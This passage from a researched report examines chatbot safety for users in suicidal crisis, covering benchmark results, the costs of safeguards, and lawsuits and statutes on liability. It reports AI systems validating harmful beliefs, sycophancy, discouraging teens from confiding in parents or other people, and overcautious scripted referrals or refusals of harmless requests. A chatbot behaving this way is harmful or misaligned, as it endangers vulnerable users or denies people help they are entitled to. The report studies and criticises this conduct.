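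OpenAI's figures for May 2026 are harder to interpret. The company reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but does not give the rate before or after. Because no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the earlier rate was at most 67 per cent if the improvement is relative, and at most 50 per cent if it is in percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed in at least a third of these deliberately difficult tests. The figures date from more than a year after Adam Raine's death, and nine months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

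### What independent tests found

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues provide a baseline from 2025. They sent each of 2,044 messages to five models, three times per model, and scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness helped write the scale. To score 5 on a suicidal message, a reply had to show compassion, ask about immediate danger, offer suitable local help and follow up.

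| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The first column makes every model look better than it is, because 60 per cent of the messages showed no crisis. The replies were scored by a language model, GPT-4o mini, whose scores were within one point of the human raters' 84 per cent of the time. The human raters were that close to each other 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini was also one of the five models tested, but its own replies got the lowest average score, so the scoring probably wasn't biased in its favour.

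Xiong and colleagues tested six general models and six specialised for mental health or medicine on eight qualities, including crisis recognition and privacy. GPT-5.1 was best at judging how serious a suicide risk was and at moving from ordinary support to urgent help. The mental-health models were consistently worse than the general ones at recognising crises, so training a model on counselling conversations doesn't by itself make it safer.

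People in distress may type badly, and the same team found that garbling users' messages lowered the quality score of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies from 4.59 to 1.92 out of 5, the largest drop of any model. People in distress may also confide things they want kept private. In the team's separate test of whether models would keep medical confidences, the general models typically revealed the secret more than half the time, which is a good reason for OpenAI to keep chat details out of its alerts.

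Both of those studies tested models without the safeguards that a company puts around them. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, instead tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. A language model played six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

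| System | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | About 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

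(Some of the averages are calculated from other figures in the paper.)

Recognising a crisis did little to prevent harm. Grok fully recognised 85 per cent of crises but still behaved harmfully in most conversations. Once the user was planning suicide, every Grok conversation contained five or more harmful behaviours, while GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23 to 10 per cent. Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' harm "crisis-agnostic", meaning that an app behaved no more safely when it recognised the crisis. But harmful behaviours doubled for "Best Friend" and tripled for Replika when users moved from suicidal thoughts to plans.

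The gap between the best and worst systems is too large to dismiss, but the exact counts are less reliable. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but this does not show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Only four of the six had accepted the initial definition of acting as a substitute for professional care, the behaviour that rose most in companion apps at the planning stage. GPT-5.4 may also have scored GPT-5.5 too leniently because both are OpenAI models, although it gave Claude the better score.

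The four sets of results for OpenAI's models look inconsistent until one compares what each team measured.

| Who measured | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Updated GPT-5, on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | 9% fell short of OpenAI's standard |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | GPT-5 nano, on single messages | 0.35% of replies to suicidal messages were harmful |
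| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-5.1, mainly on existing sets of questions and messages | Best of 12 models at judging suicide risk |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in the public product, over 20 turns | 48.3% of conversations had at least one harmful behaviour |

Conversation length explains part of the difference. If each reply independently had a 3.2 per cent chance of containing a harmful behaviour, the same system would fail 3.2 per cent of the time in a test of single replies and 48 per cent of the time in a test of 20-turn conversations. The standards also differ, since a reply can be bad enough for Liao and colleagues to flag but not bad enough for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues to give it their lowest score. None of the results can confirm or refute OpenAI's claim of a 65 per cent improvement. To check that claim, an outside team would have to run the old and new versions on the same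 conversations.

### What safeguards cost the people they protect

A chatbot that avoids every risky subject will fail people who need an answer. There is little evidence that current models do this to distressed users. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues included 1,231 messages with no sign of crisis in their test, and gave the lowest score to replies that wrongly assumed a crisis and caused distress. No model got that score on more than 0.4 per cent of its replies. But a reply that politely gave a needless helpline number would probably have lost only about a point, so milder overreaction could be much more common. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without its safety summaries, but that was an internal test of one safeguard.

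OpenAI has accepted that its October 2026 rules will lead ChatGPT to refuse some harmless requests. ChatGPT will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for minors even if nothing suggests violent intent. For example, a 17-year-old who hunts with his family may not get a useful answer about storing a rifle safely.

Someone who has just written that nobody listens may take a scripted reply, with a telephone number and a stock sentence of sympathy, as another rejection. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models relied heavily on formulaic replies and often misread the user's circumstances. But none of the three teams had people in distress whom they could ask how the replies felt, so it remains unclear how many people feel rejected by a referral and how many are relieved to get one.

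Referring users to professional help also works only where that help exists. Nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, according to figures that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite, and sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000. For many of these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no professional help. The need is great, but that is not evidence that a general chatbot meets it safely. A harmful reply may also be more dangerous where no clinician is available to correct it.

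Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective. She prefers better parental controls and targeted safeguards that don't cut children off from useful tools. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank whose donors have included large technology companies. Her objection is strongest for teenagers who can't talk to their parents, but weaker for companion characters because they did so badly with the simulated teenagers in Singapore's test.

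That test also suggests that safety and warmth conflict less than critics of safeguards fear. With users who had suicidal thoughts, companion apps showed non-judgmental listening 60 per cent as often as general chatbots did. They also gave far fewer crisis referrals, with coverage of 5.4 per cent against 82.9 per cent. In one conversation that Liao and colleagues describe, a general chatbot acknowledged the danger, asked about immediate intent, gave local crisis resources and talked about the user's concern for his family. Replying this way takes more skill than following a script but doesn't require the chatbot to take more risks.

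OpenAI could test whether such replies help more than short referrals. It could randomly give users who trigger a low-level flag one or the other, using only replies that clinicians consider safe, and compare how many then contact a helpline or a person they trust. It would have to tell users about the study and protect their data.

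## Who is legally responsible for a chatbot's advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer was wrong, and a page it linked to gave the correct rule. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the claim to a tribunal that handles small disputes in British Columbia.

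In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's answer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

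Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. He decided the case on documents alone. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada never filed the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a "low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially.

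Causation was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot, the loss was the difference between two fares, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full price. The loss from a suicide cannot be calculated this way. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision therefore offers little guidance on how carefully a company must design or test a language model.

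If other courts adopted Rivers's reasoning, a chatbot's operator would be responsible to the user for its advice, even if another company built the software. NEDA could not have sent an injured visitor to Cass for compensation, though it might have recovered the money from Cass under their contract. AskVet would be responsible for VERA's advice, but American courts mostly treat pets as property and often limit damages to market value, which is close to nothing for an elderly dog.

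California has since barred a related defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or blame someone else.

### What an injured person has to prove

Most of the injury suits are American, and state law governs them. The details vary, but the main theories look like this.

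| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove | Where causation is hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | Separating the effect of a feature, such as memory, from the person's illness or circumstances |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and did not warn adequately | Showing that the user, or a parent, would have heeded a warning |
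| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and fell short of it, causing injury | Showing that a careful company's response would have changed what the person did |
| Unlicensed practice | The service amounted to therapy or medicine, which the law reserves for licensed people | Showing that the injury came from passing off the chatbot as qualified |

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Bowen Wan's parents could argue that a ban on personal dosing schedules would have saved her, and OpenAI could answer that such a ban would deprive other patients of useful help.

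In a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for several families list the ChatGPT features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. Most of these features also make ChatGPT useful, so the two sides may argue hard over whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

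The same evidence can strengthen one legal claim and weaken another. If Adam Raine ignored more than 100 referrals to help, a jury may doubt that one more warning would have saved him, which weakens a claim for failure to warn. But it also supports the argument that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently.

Some plaintiffs try to prove negligence by showing that the company broke a criminal statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four such suits among the first eight, all citing California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Although a company can be negligent towards a user it has never heard of, it can hardly encourage that user deliberately. A model has no legal personality, and if nobody at OpenAI read the messages, no employee chose to encourage anyone.

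Plaintiffs in civil cases usually have to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Wan's parents must therefore show that coming off the drug more than doubled her risk of dying, and that she would have stayed on it without ChatGPT's advice. If a jury thought each step 70 per cent likely, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be only 49 per cent. Juries rarely multiply like this, and California courts ask whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which need not be the only cause. But conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

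Allan Brooks faces a different difficulty because his injury is mainly psychological. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a December 2025 federal ruling on online gambling, in which the judge dismissed addiction claims because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. Brooks sued in California, so that ruling does not decide his case.

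### The Garcia ruling

The most influential ruling so far came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit over her son Sewell Setzer. Character.AI asked federal judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. Assuming the allegations were true, Conway let most of the claims proceed, including claims against Google, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Strict product liability requires a product, and Character.AI argued that its app was a service. Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, and earlier judges had rejected claims that video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* books had led to violence. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in it.

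Lawyers give conflicting accounts of this ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while the Mondaq article treats the question as open. Conway classified the app as a product, but only for part of the case and on untested facts.

The law professor Eric Goldman rejects her distinction in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is a form of expression. This is persuasive for sycophancy, which shows only in what the model writes, but less so for a missing age check, which a lawyer can describe without quoting the chatbot's replies. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, forbids compulsory age checks online. A month later the US Supreme Court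 upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites, so the First Amendment does not forbid all such checks.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment gives its users a right to receive its characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" the output to be speech "at this stage". She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in 2024 about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

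Goldman answers that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court could only ask whose speech they are. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". Goldman and FIRE may well win this point in a higher court, but that would not end every case, just as the First Amendment does not abolish malpractice suits against doctors whose words injure patients.

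Conway's decision on Google could matter for companies that build on somebody else's model. She allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker to proceed, because Google had allegedly supplied technology and helped to integrate it. Goldman fears that any company licensing out a model could become liable for its customers' chatbots. But under the rule Conway applied, a component maker is liable only if the component itself is defective or the maker takes a substantial part in an integration that causes the defect. If OpenAI only sold AskVet access to a standard model, it would have a good defence to a claim about VERA.

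Garcia and the companies settled in January 2026, before the court decided the case on its merits, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can follow it but don't have to. People with unresolved claims against Character.AI now face another obstacle, because a US bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company.

### Defences that no court has settled

OpenAI has adopted the service argument too, describing ChatGPT in the San Francisco cases as a "software based service". If a court accepted that description, it would defeat strict product liability, but a company that provides a service carelessly can still be liable for negligence. The National Law Review article therefore goes too far in predicting that the description would be "dispositive".

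Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI probably can't describe them as somebody else's information. According to National Law Review, a Section 230 defence is highly unlikely to succeed, but no appeal court appears to have ruled on whether the law covers a chatbot's advice.

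The social-media cases partly indicate how courts may treat chatbot companies. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and on 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Meta expects to win on appeal. Chatbot companies have a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta because their own systems write the text. Their free-speech defence may be stronger, because families mostly blame what the chatbot wrote, so a judge can't easily set the content aside.

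OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT has a basis in product law, but manufacturers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI publishes its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would have difficulty arguing that such conversations were unforeseeable. Minors can often cancel contracts such as terms of use, and those terms don't bind someone like Suzanne Adams, who was not part of her son's conversations. A jury may still reduce an adult user's damages to reflect the user's share of the fault.

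A defendant is also usually not liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. OpenAI is relying on this rule in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Field (2026) reports that on 21 October the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that the plaintiffs had amended their complaints and OpenAI had again asked for dismissal. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

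OpenAI's argument is strongest if the gunman asked neutral questions that a library could have answered. But one victim's widow alleges in her complaint, as quoted by Hindustan Times, that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots". If he revealed his intentions in the logged chats, the question becomes whether OpenAI had a duty to notice and act.

In another suit, a North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, so he would have to prove there was a plot before he could prove that ChatGPT contributed to it.

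### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity* (Batt, 2026) explains that a judicial council coordinated proceeding (JCCP) lets one California court handle many similar cases together. The cases stay separate, but a single judge manages the evidence and the common legal questions. In the social-media litigation, the court chose one plaintiff's case to try first because its outcome would influence settlement talks in thousands of others.

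The order of 3 February 2026 brought together twelve cases, including those of the Raine family, Brooks and Adams's estate. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination saves a defendant from arguing the same points in several counties, but it can delay cases that are further along. The order paused all twelve until a trial judge took over.

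The proceeding had quickly grown to about two dozen suits by July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December the local site Focal News put the total at 33 in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), but other outlets do not seem to have confirmed that figure. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused any of the injuries.

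The newer cases may be harder to manage together. According to the original petition, the first eight cases involved the same product and even the same version, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o is defective. But Mathias Habib died after OpenAI withdrew that model from the app, so his parents may need separate evidence about whichever model replied to him.

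Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI in federal court over his own death, separately from the suit over his mother's. OpenAI asked for dismissal because the two cases overlap, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that a system might encourage violence towards others without encouraging suicide, or the reverse. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had done either.

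### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages. The suits therefore don't amount to eight independent investigations.

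The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, alleging that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. This makes causation less of an obstacle, because a state can often win penalties for a misleading claim without proving that it led to a particular death. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told the chatbot, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

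The states also claim that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. Such claims have a mixed record against manufacturers. Oklahoma's highest court, for example, rejected one in 2021 in a case about opioid painkillers.

According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states' demands include penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these share human values, which has little to do with whether the company misled parents.

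OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Some of the allegations may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August. The new version could weaken the case for a court order about future conduct, but it would not excuse misleading statements the company had already made.

Florida had sued on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman and adds product-liability claims to the consumer-protection ones. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that the state wants to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. No court has yet tested the allegations in any of the nine suits at trial.

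### What the new statutes require

Lawsuits apply general law after an injury. Several governments have also passed rules that tell chatbot operators what to do beforehand.

| Law | In force since | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a published protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including crisis referrals. Known minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break. | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
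| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Companions must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also remind users regularly that they are not human. | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | August 2025 | Companies may not offer therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks but not to treat clients. | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
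| China, rules on human-like services | July 2026 | The draft of December 2025 required a human to take over when a user explicitly raised suicide, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. | Regulators |

The California and New York laws would clearly have covered a service like Eliza or Sewell Setzer's character. The duty to refer suicidal users to help would have made a noticeable difference in Eliza's case, because the chatbot apparently never did this. It would have made less difference for Adam Raine, because ChatGPT referred him to help many times. The protocol California requires must also aim to prevent harmful content, which is closer to what his parents say went wrong.

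It is less certain that these laws cover ChatGPT. California's definition includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has other uses, so it probably falls within the definition, though OpenAI could argue that it sells a general assistant. Mathias Habib died after California's law took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, and it is unclear whether his family could rely on it.

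The crisis rules in the two laws concern suicide and self-harm. Even if the laws cover ChatGPT, those rules would not have required OpenAI to stop a dosing schedule like Wan's, correct Brooks's mathematics or challenge Soelberg's suspicions of his mother. China's draft also banned emotional manipulation, so it would have covered Eliza's claims about Pierre's family as well as the chatbot's replies about suicide.

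Illinois's law could apply to a company that offers a character called "Therapist" as a treatment service. Sophie Rottenberg's Harry is a harder case, because she created the therapist herself with a prompt. The law might not apply to Tessa either, because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The law would not cover advice about epilepsy drugs.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a health-care licence. This addresses part of the unlicensed-practice theory, because the state would not have to show that anyone believed the chatbot was licensed. In Garcia's case, Conway noted that the complaint described characters labelled as psychologists and therapists but never specifically alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed.

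Congress has been slower. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that senators have proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. Senators have also proposed an AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability concepts to AI. But on 4 December 2026, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still wrote that the eight states had acted without waiting for federal rules.

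The European Union has settled by statute whether software is a product or a service. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026, as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, and courts can presume causation in some technically complex cases. It applies only to products placed on the market after the deadline, so Pierre's widow in Belgium cannot rely on it.

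Almost none of these laws cover VERA, because it was not a companion or a therapist and the patient was a dog. AB 489 might apply to AskVet's later description of VERA as an "AI veterinarian", since California licenses vets under the same division of its code as doctors. But AskVet could comply by changing the description, and the law would not require a vet to examine a dog before the chatbot recommended euthanasia.
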